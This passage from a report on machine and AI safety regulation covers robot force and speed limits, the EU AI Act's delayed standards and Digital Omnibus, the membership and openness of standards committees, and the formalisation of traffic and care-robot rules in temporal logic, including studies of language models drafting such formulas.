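For the chest, the specification used a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. For a robot whose moving part has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, m is 8 kilograms. With F at 280 newtons, the highest permitted speed is 0.63 m/s. A robot with an effective mass of 30 kilograms would have to slow to 0.43 m/s. The arm in the packing hall moves at 1 m/s, so it would exceed the limit in both cases.

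The specification limited pressure as well as force, because the same force hurts more when applied through a narrow edge. A robot that moves gently is still dangerous if it is holding a knife, so the second part of ISO 10218 covers the tool and the load as well as the arm.

Both methods give an inspector something to measure, whether a distance, a stopping time or the force on a test device. Choosing the limits also involves a value judgment, because setting one at the onset of pain means accepting that a robot may bump into workers if the contact is barely painful.

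### Machines that learn and machines that fall over

The formulas work best when a simple sensor triggers a simple response, such as stopping the robot when a person breaks a light beam. Adler and Klaes, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, explain why machine learning fits this scheme badly. They wrote about the older directive and its standards.

Functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508, deal with protective devices that might fail. An engineer rates how much harm a failure could do and uses that rating to derive a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Tables then list which precautions to take at each stage of software development. These precautions are meant for software that a programmer wrote step by step. A neural network that recognises people is not written this way, so it has no programmer's reasoning to review line by line, and many of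 the precautions have no obvious counterpart.

New tables of precautions for machine learning would not be enough, because nobody has measured how well the old precautions work. The standards set failure rates for random hardware faults but not for software faults, which they treat as systematic. If the standards applied the hardware targets to learned software, it would often miss them. Adler and Klaes cite a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands for SIL 4, while common image classifiers err between once in 10 and once in 1,000 attempts.

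Robots rarely need SIL 4, the strictest level, but the gap remains large at SIL 2, a common level for robots. At SIL 2, a function in constant use may have at most about one dangerous failure per million hours. A mobile robot that meets ten people an hour and misses one in 1,000 fails once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as SIL 2 allows. Real robots take many pictures of each person, which helps unless something like dark overalls makes the robot miss the person in every picture.

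A learned protective function also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that recognises workers by their warmth. Thick clothing can hide that warmth, so the maker might have to restrict what people wear. Swerving around a person is even harder than stopping, because the robot has to predict where the person will go. Adler and Klaes therefore want makers to argue for the safety of each system in an assurance case (also called a safety case). In 2024 ISO and its sister body IEC published a technical report on AI in safety functions, but a technical report is only for information and sets no requirements.

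Humanoid robots challenge a more basic assumption, that a machine is safe once it has stopped. A two-legged robot falls over if an emergency stop cuts its power. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit someone 1.7 metres away, beyond the 1.10 metres calculated above. If it topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, more than ten times the highest speed the chest limit allowed. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Until that standard is finished, makers of humanoids have to show in some other way that they have met the general duty.

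### The AI Act's missing standards

The same method produced a much larger gap in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone programs in sensitive fields, such as software that ranks job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves the details of how to do this to the standards.

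The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. That July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity as open for public comment until the 30th. The drafts on bias and data quality had not yet reached public comment.

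By then the legislators had agreed to postpone the start. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it back 16 months to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The purpose was to have the necessary standards and other support in place first, according to the summary of Parliament's vote in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

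Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement that the Commission had proposed. The duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council of member states rejected this and set fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan around a known deadline, but it will not change automatically if the standards are late again.

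The standards are voluntary, so a maker could in theory have tried to prove an appropriate level of accuracy without waiting for them. Each maker would then have had to interpret the law for itself, which is the repeated work that Kaplow's analysis of vague laws predicts. The postponement suggests that legislators did not consider this realistic for thousands of firms at once. It also means that a private committee's slow work helped to delay a public law. Some of the companies represented on such a committee may benefit from the delay, though this doesn't show that any of them caused it.

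Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought time. Progress since then has been modest. The first of the standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. (The Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models rely for now on a code of practice, because the Commission has not requested standards for them.)

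In the same month, the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the law aims to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Four years would still be slow for AI. If the AI standards took four years from the May 2023 request, they would be ready in May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk duties begin. If they took six, they would be ready in May 2029, after all the duties have started.

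The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when standards are not ready. These could have filled the gap in the AI Act, but Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in its *Policy brief* that introducing them in more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The consumer organisation ANEC agrees that standards should arrive on time, but says in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (CEN and CENELEC) that speed must not reduce openness and broad participation.

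### Taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach

Besides postponing the duties for machinery, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from section A to section B of the AI Act's annex of product laws. Products under section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while for products under section B those requirements take effect only through the product law. As Cuatrecasas explains, the Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. Until those acts or matching standards exist, makers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

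The makers argue that one machine should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The company with the packing robot would already have to assess its hazards, document its design and follow machinery standards. The AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for the software that detects people, with its own standards and vocabulary. If the two sets differed on what to test or record, the company would have spent effort reconciling them without making anyone safer. Parliament gives the same reason in its summary and promises an equivalent level of health and safety.

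The Machinery Regulation also addresses AI more than its critics suggest. If a safety component has "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, an outside body must assess it, even if the maker followed every standard. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep the machine within its defined task and space and record data about safety-related decisions. But the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed duties on training data, and a maker could argue that a network that stops learning before sale is not self-evolving.

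In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They imagine a forklift with an AI system that should brake when it detects a person. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to react, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure, because there is no record. Even the log that the Machinery Regulation requires would not necessarily help the driver, since its purpose is to let the manufacturer prove compliance to an authority on request.

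Ståhl and Romani respond to the argument about duplication by saying that the AI Act already had ways to avoid it. The Omnibus itself contains an alternative to its approach to machinery. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service, toys, lifts and medical devices remain under the Act, and the Commission can limit the Act's application where their own laws already contain similar AI requirements. The Act's duties therefore apply to these products until someone identifies an overlap. For machinery, the duties take effect only once the Commission has written them into machinery law.

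Ståhl and Romani also object to relying on standards in the meantime, because a standard can specify how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. Even if the forklift maker follows the AI Act's standard on logging, an inspector can't insist on the logs unless the law that applies to the maker requires them.

The duties for AI built into other products don't start until August 2028, so the unions have less reason than it seems to fear a gap before then. It matters more whether the Commission adopts complete rules by that date, and when it makes them apply. The legislators set a deadline for adoption, but makers will probably ask for time to adapt after that, and forklifts could then be exempt from duties that already apply to lifts.

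The Omnibus excludes AI that merely assists users or improves performance from the definition of a "safety component", provided its failure poses no risk to health or safety. This exclusion seems reasonable for software that plans an efficient route through a warehouse. Ståhl and Romani worry that narrowing the definition further could remove a forklift's AI-supported braking from the high-risk category, on the grounds that the driver is still supposed to brake.

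### Who writes the standards and who can read them

The AI standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. In January, Euronews (2025) reported figures on its membership from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Microsoft and IBM each had four members, Google at least three and Amazon two. Civil society made up 9 per cent of the membership.

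The argument for letting companies take part is that they know their own products, which is also Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based requirements. Few people object when engineers from robot companies agree on how to measure a stopping distance, but the arrangement is harder to defend for bias in recruitment software, where a committee may have to decide how much worse a program is allowed to treat one group of applicants than another. ANEC argues that standards should remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, so the Commission should write clearer requests and keep final responsibility for the result. In a clear request about bias, the Commission would state which differences are unacceptable and ask the committee only how to measure them.

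The Commission has some influence over JTC 21. Seven of its officials are non-voting observers there, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It can also refuse to cite a standard, but refusing means more delay, and the Commission has already given in to delay once.

Access to the finished standards is also limited, because the publishers own the copyright and sell copies. A warehouse worker may have to pay to find out how hard a robot is allowed to hit her. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of Public.Resource.Org, an American group that had requested European standards on toy safety. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. A Commission official said that standards should therefore be "public, free, and accessible", according to a hearing summary by the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory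 committee of employers, unions and other groups. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say they support free reading access but want to uphold copyright, because sales help pay for the work.

The ruling did not settle whether the public may also see how a standard was developed. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of one JTC 21 working group and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that the responsible department did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations, although its officials attend the committee's meetings. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

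The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is a letter Anjinho sent to the Commission's president in April 2026. She wrote that the Commission had clarified its oversight but that important questions about transparency remained, and she asked whether the Commission had any legal means of making the standards bodies more open.

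In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she asked it to use its existing means to encourage the bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions.

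The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission, which has so far treated the drafting as a matter for the standards bodies. A change in the law could go further. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for a group that promotes open-source software, lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the elements of the Commission's October proposal. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal.

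## Writing a safety rule in formal logic

An exact formula gives the separation distance for a robot arm, but an engineer still has to read the rest of the standard to learn when the formula applies. A formal rule puts the conditions and exceptions in the same notation as the formula, so a computer can check them together.

Most of this work starts from traffic law, much of which is vague. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain that the law is vague because courts have to decide cases in which nobody measured the distance or the speed. An automated car records both, so a rule for it can be exact. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) add in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that engineers cannot build a rule into the car's planning software or check compliance automatically until somebody has formalised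 it.

### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues divide the work into four steps, from extracting the law to composing the formula. They also chose numbers and tested the result on real traffic. With a legal review at the end, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Collect the legal text, including court decisions and commentaries, which often settle what the words of a statute mean.
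2. Restate the rule in ordinary language, with a separate sentence for each case it covers. Lawyers can check this version without knowing any logic.
3. Define each term as a predicate, which is a statement about measurable quantities that is either true or false at a given moment.
4. Choose numbers for the thresholds.
5. Join the predicates with operators for time, such as "always" and "until".
6. Run the formula on recordings of real behaviour. Ask lawyers to review the breaches that a police officer would have ignored and the dangerous driving that the formula missed.

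Most of the legal judgement goes into the third and fourth steps. These are some of the definitions that the team used for German motorways:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane are moving at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Braking abruptly without reason | Braking harder than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead, or more than 2 m/s² harder than a vehicle ahead that is still at a safe distance |
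| Impeding traffic | Driving at least 54 km/h slower than the road and the vehicle allow, with no slow vehicle ahead |
| Cutting in | A vehicle occupies more than one lane, including ours, and points towards ours |

The team lists the numbers as user-defined parameters. Another team could choose different ones and find different breaches in the same recording.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

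The simple rule for following another car, □ (ahead(c) → gap(c) ≥ d(v, w)), still needs a definition of d. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the best-known one, as part of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model. RSS is an attempt to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. It formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

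For the first of these, they consider the worst case that a driver could reasonably expect. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond and happens to be accelerating during that time. Then it brakes too, but less hard than the car in front. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car responds after t seconds, accelerates by at most a until then, and afterwards brakes by at least r. The front car brakes by at most f. The smallest safe gap is

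d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2r − w² / 2f

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², r = 4 m/s² and f = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vt | How far the rear car travels before responding, at its original speed | 20.0 m |
| ½at² | The extra distance it covers by accelerating | 1.0 m |
| (v + at)² / 2r | Its braking distance from the 22 m/s it has now reached | 60.5 m |
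| − w² / 2f | The distance the front car covers before it stops | −25.0 m |
| d | The smallest safe gap | 56.5 m |

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars' speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

If the regulator assumes that the rear car will brake at a rate of at least 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 40.3 metres and the safe gap to 36.3. The formula is unchanged, but cars may drive 20 metres closer together. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed can carry about 1,760 vehicles an hour instead of 1,180. But the rear car has to brake harder in an emergency, which is worse for its passengers and for whoever is behind it.

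The other parameters affect the distance as much. Halving the response time cuts the original 56.5 metres to 40.4. Assuming the front car could stop instantly raises the original distance to 81.5 metres, since the last term disappears and every car ahead counts as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and argue that regulators should set the parameters because these values determine what each driver may assume about the others. At 60 km/h, the parameters in the table give 43.9 metres, while UN Regulation 157 requires 26.7.

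RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap becomes too short. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at r or more, or stay stopped if it has already stopped, until the gap is safe again. A car that always follows these rules never hits the car in front, provided the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this for cars moving in a line, done with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

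Drafters of other rules can learn from how RSS handles several cars at once. The car calculates a maximum acceleration for each neighbour separately and obeys the lowest. These limits cannot conflict because each one only restricts acceleration. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### A traffic rule with an exception

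RSS starts from a general principle of care. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that it therefore has no basis in national law. They prefer to start from the statute, as did the earlier motorway paper, which combined the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws), court decisions and advice from lawyers.

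Its formulas use metric temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can express durations. Some of its operators are:

- G: always, another way of writing the box □
- F: at some later time
- O[0, 3 s]: at least once in the last three seconds
- P: at the previous moment

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". With shortened names, the rule on following distance is

G ( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in ) → gap ≥ d )

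The formula requires a car to keep a gap of at least d at all times from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. The expression "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is true when the manoeuvre begins, because the vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so just before. Without the exception, a car would break the rule whenever another driver squeezed in front of it.

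UN Regulation 157 requires the car to restore the gap "at the next available opportunity", which the formula replaces with a limit of three seconds. Suppose a car moves in 30 metres ahead, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and d is the RSS distance from the table. If the car behind waits a second and then brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, the gap grows to 34 metres. At its lower speed, the car needs only 32.5 metres, so three seconds is enough without hard braking.

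Maierhofer and colleagues formalised nine such rules and checked eight of them against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Each recording lasted several seconds, and most came from highD, the drone footage of German motorways that researchers also used to compare driver models for the UN regulation.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Obey the speed limit | 77.9% |
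| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not pass on the right, with exceptions | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of the drivers broke at least one rule within seconds, although the parameters in the safe-distance formula were lenient. The team assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is faster than people can manage, and braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the car in front. When both cars drive at 20 m/s, the required gap is only 7 metres, an eighth of the RSS figure above. The gap is longer when the car behind is faster, such as 35 metres for a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s. More than a third of the drivers still followed too closely by this formula. A lawyer reviewing these cases would probably blame the drivers and might ask for a longer required gap.

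All the vehicles complied with the three remaining rules, which cover stopping, turning round and leaving room for ambulances in a traffic jam. None of those situations arose in the recordings, so the perfect scores show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

Such scores can mislead in another way, because an "if, then" formula counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false. The stop-sign rule in the intersection paper requires a car to stand still for three seconds, less than a metre from the stop line, before crossing it. About 90 per cent of vehicles at two real intersections counted as complying, but most of them never passed a stop sign. Among drivers who faced one, the share must have been lower. Some rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. A police officer might let many of them go, and a regulator would have to decide whether to be as lenient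 with an automated car.

The intersection rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, police signals and blocked views. Anyone adopting a set of formal rules should read its list of exclusions as closely as its formulas.

### How far a rule is from being broken

A true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish a gap one centimetre too short from a gap 50 metres too short. Some temporal logics therefore also define robustness, a number that is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks the rule, and whose magnitude grows with the distance from the boundary between the two. For the following-distance rule, robustness at any moment is the gap minus the required gap, d. If d is 56.5 metres, a gap of 62 metres has a robustness of 5.5 and a gap of 53 metres has a robustness of −3.5.

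The logical operators become arithmetic operations: "A and B" takes the lower of the two numbers, "A or B" takes the higher, "not" changes the sign, and "always" takes the lowest number over the whole recording. If d stays at 56.5 metres and the gap is 62, 58, 53 and 57 metres in turn, the gap minus d is 5.5, 1.5, −3.5 and 0.5, so the drive scores −3.5.

Planning software can use this number to choose between two manoeuvres that both break a rule, or to keep a margin when neither does. A regulator could use it to find drivers or cars that only just pass every test. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider it useful for laws that require a "sufficient" distance.

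Robustness has two weaknesses that a regulator should know about. First, "always" keeps only the worst moment, so a car that is 3.5 metres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that stays that close for an hour. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that combines the size of a breach with its timing in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. Second, a formula can join rules with different units. If a car is 3.5 metres too close and 2 m/s too fast, taking the lower score means comparing metres with metres per second, and somebody has to decide how many metres too close are as bad as each metre per second too fast.

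### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a car can't follow every rule and keep moving. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook suggests leaving a metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a car may be unable to pass it without ignoring one of the handbooks. The car could obey both by waiting for the vehicle to move, but that might take hours.

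A rulebook settles such conflicts by ranking the rules by importance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the idea for nuTonomy's driverless cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule includes a measure of how badly a course of action would violate it. The car compares its options on the highest-ranked rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

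Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.9 metres wide, and the cyclist takes up the 1.2 metres nearest the kerb. The rules require a clearance of 1.5 metres, but the lane has room for only 0.4 metres. No traffic is coming the other way. The solid line continues for a kilometre, and the cyclist is riding at 15 km/h, while the car would otherwise travel at 50 km/h.

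| Option | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 1.1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 1.1 m | 0 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 168 s |

If keeping clearance from the cyclist ranks first, not crossing the line second and avoiding delay third, the car stays behind the cyclist. If avoiding delay ranks above not crossing the line, the car crosses the line to pass. As long as clearance ranks first, it never squeezes past. If the cyclist falls into the car's path too close for the car to stop, and a rule against collisions ranks highest, the car crosses the line.

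German courts have in effect treated not crossing a solid line as more important than avoiding delay. One judicial rule collected in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) forbids a driver even to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing a solid line. Another allows crossing "only in exceptional cases", which a programmer would have to list or define.

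The main alternative to ranking is to multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. With invented weights of 10 per metre of missing clearance, 5 per metre over the line and 0.05 per second of delay, squeezing past scores 11, crossing 5.5 and waiting 8.4, so the car crosses. If the solid line lasts only 500 metres, the delay is halved, waiting scores 4.2, and the car waits. Many drivers would make the same choices, and a strict ranking cannot reproduce them, because under it even an hour's delay does not justify touching the line. But it is hard to tell from the three weights what the car will do on a given road, and a ranking is easier for a legislator to debate. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary between situations and take great effort to tune.

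Rankings need some refinement in practice, because a strict ranking lets a millimetre of extra clearance outweigh any breach of a lower rule. The planner built by Halder and colleagues sorts violations into steps, so two options in the same step count as equal and are compared on the next rule. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked. If nobody has ranked the rule against crossing the line relative to the rule against delay, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the vehicle should cross or wait. Halder and colleagues avoid this by ranking every rule, which means somebody must settle each conflict beforehand. In their example, a vehicle has broken down in the lane. The best path passes it and returns to the lane, although another path makes more progress by staying out of the lane.

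### From a principle to a rule for a care robot

The SLEEC method (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules) starts from principles such as dignity and kindness, which are harder to measure than distances or lane markings. People who know the setting list the principles that matter there and the things the robot can do. They then look for situations in which an action could violate a principle, and write a rule for each situation. Each rule has a default followed by exceptions that begin with "unless".

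*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* applies the method to a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to their diets. Its authors wrote nine rules and revised them after feedback from outside experts. One of the rules, slightly reworded, covers a pause during training:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
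- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
- unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her on the screen what she would like to do,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session, tell her so and alert a nurse.

The default and the encouragement serve the patient's health. Asking her what she wants protects her autonomy, even if she then exercises less. Calling the nurse puts avoiding harm above both. Each "unless" therefore lets one principle override another, as a higher rule does in a rulebook, but only in the situation described.

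The order of the exceptions matters because the last one that applies overrides the others. If the last two were swapped, a patient in pain whom the robot had already encouraged would get a question on a screen instead of help from a nurse.

The order in the published rule is also open to dispute, because the robot considers physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. The paper defends this as proportionate, since it avoids interrupting a session when someone merely lacks motivation, and leaves severe problems to the robot's main program. A physiotherapist might reply that the robot should not start by telling a patient to keep going when she has stopped because her knee hurts. The physiotherapist can make this objection without reading any code, which is a strong argument for the format.

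The rule is still not fully formal, because a programmer has to define "physical problem" using what the robot can detect, such as the patient's answers or the heart rate and glucose readings from her smartwatch. A sore knee wouldn't show up in either reading, so the robot would depend on her mentioning it.

### Translating the law with language models

Formalising a law by hand is slow. According to Manas and colleagues, encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a small part, such as motorway driving. Language models could do much of the drafting, and two studies from 2026 tested how well they do.

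Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to translate 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical statements. German courts had derived the rules from the solid white line. The model translated 12 rules correctly when the prompt contained 19 worked examples, and 11 when the researchers first rewrote the rules in a simplified, more logical English. It did best, with 15 correct, when the prompt contained no examples but made it work in stages. It had to identify who may or must do what, describe the road scene, including unstated facts the rule depends on, write the logic, and then present the result with an explanation.

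With only 20 rules, a difference of three or four could be chance. The errors are more informative:

- One translation turned "straight ahead or turning left" into "straight ahead and turning left".
- No method expressed the connection between a narrow lane and the ban on starting to overtake.
- "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, partly because basic Prolog has no operators for time.
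- The model recognised many exceptions but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules prevails.
- It translated "safe distance" as a predicate called safe_distance and gave no number.

All three methods also failed on two rules that impose no duty. One states that crossing the line does not in itself breach the separate ban on overtaking. The other allows a pedestrian crossing the road to trust that no car will come from the left in the oncoming lane.

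A newer model would probably avoid some of these mistakes, but it still could not extract a numerical safe distance from a law that doesn't specify one.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, took on a larger body of law, the driving code of Virginia. They used 108 sections that apply to automated cars and for which nobody had yet written a formula. The sections average 273 words, compared with nine for the sentences in a standard test set. Their system works in rounds:

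1. Two language models, each run at two settings, write four candidate formulas for a section.
2. Software converts the formulas into a form that it can compare, and finds sequences of events that one formula permits and another forbids.
3. A panel of language models judges whether each sequence complies with the text of the law.
4. The four writers revise their formulas in the light of these judgements, until the results agree closely enough.

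The system's formulas had the right meaning 96 and 100 per cent of the time on two sets of short sentences from which the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. The Virginia code had no correct answers to compare with, so people judged whether the law also forbade one short sequence of events that each formula forbade. The formulas passed in 89 of 106 sections (84 per cent).

This check can reveal that a formula is too strict, but not that it is too lenient, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety rule. The section on emergency vehicles is an example. It requires drivers to pull over and stop as quickly as conditions permit when an ambulance approaches with its siren on, and to stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. In simplified form, the system's formula is

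G ( siren ∧ ¬officer → F ( pulled_over until released ) )

Saha and colleagues present the formula as a success, and it handles "unless" and "until" well. But F means only "at some later time", so a driver who held up the ambulance for ten minutes and then pulled over would satisfy the formula. Metric temporal logic could set a deadline, such as F[0, 10 s], but someone would have to decide how many seconds "as quickly as conditions permit" allows.

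The most common fault was missing vocabulary. The formulas could use only a fixed list of 352 predicates, which another language model had compiled from the driving code. Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely, ignoring lane markings and more. The system reduced all of it to G ¬aggressive_driving, which, like "Safe(t)", doesn't define the behavior a car must avoid. The system often dropped distances in feet and speeds in miles per hour in the same way.

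The system's intermediate results may be as useful to legislators as the final formulas. Before any revision, the four candidates had the same meaning for 87 per cent of the short test sentences but for only 25 per cent of the Virginia sections. Some of the differences come from mistakes by the models, and some from wording that people could also read in different ways. A legislature could run a draft law through such a system before voting on it and have its lawyers examine the sequences of events for which the formulas give different results.

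## What a formally specified rule can and cannot guarantee

Once lawyers have settled on one reading of a law, a regulator can put that reading into logic and require every maker to satisfy it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A computer can check a design against a formula before anyone uses the machine.
2. Writing the formulas exposes requirements that contradict each other.
3. The same formula gives the same verdict on every maker's data.
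4. After a crash, the recorded data settle whether the system breached its duty.

When all four conditions hold, a formal rule catches mistakes earlier than a duty interpreted after an accident, and it leaves less to officials' judgment.

Work in aviation gives some evidence that autonomous systems can be checked before use. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which researchers wrote three passages from the Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots, in temporal logic. One passage requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if they might collide. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to test a model of a pilotless aircraft's control system. Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise all of the regulations, which run to about 15,000 words.

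Such a check can reveal faults that testers would find only by luck. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle with three components, each simple enough on its own. One planned the path, one braked hard if the vehicle strayed towards an obstacle, and one limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering. On a tight turn into traffic, facing a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the vehicle stray from its path. The braking component then slowed the vehicle, which tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of the junction.

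Writing rules formally can expose contradictions even if nobody completes a proof. For example, the conflict between Singapore's rules on the one-metre gap and the solid double line becomes obvious once somebody writes both as conditions on the same car. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues think that using formal methods to question a design early is often more valuable than the guarantee a proof provides.

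A shared formula does not guarantee that makers are treated equally. If the rule applies "when the system detects a pedestrian" and each maker sets its own threshold for detection, a maker with a poor detector has fewer occasions to break the rule. The regulator also has to define or test the predicates.

Recorded data can also show that a car broke a rule without showing why. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare a car that speeds because it is wrong about the limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the best way to avoid an accident. A log of speeds looks the same in both cases. They favour putting high-level decisions in a separate component whose goals and beliefs an inspector can examine. They note that avoiding an accident would not excuse the car in Germany, where the law forbids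 speeding even to save a life.

### Fields without a rulebook to translate

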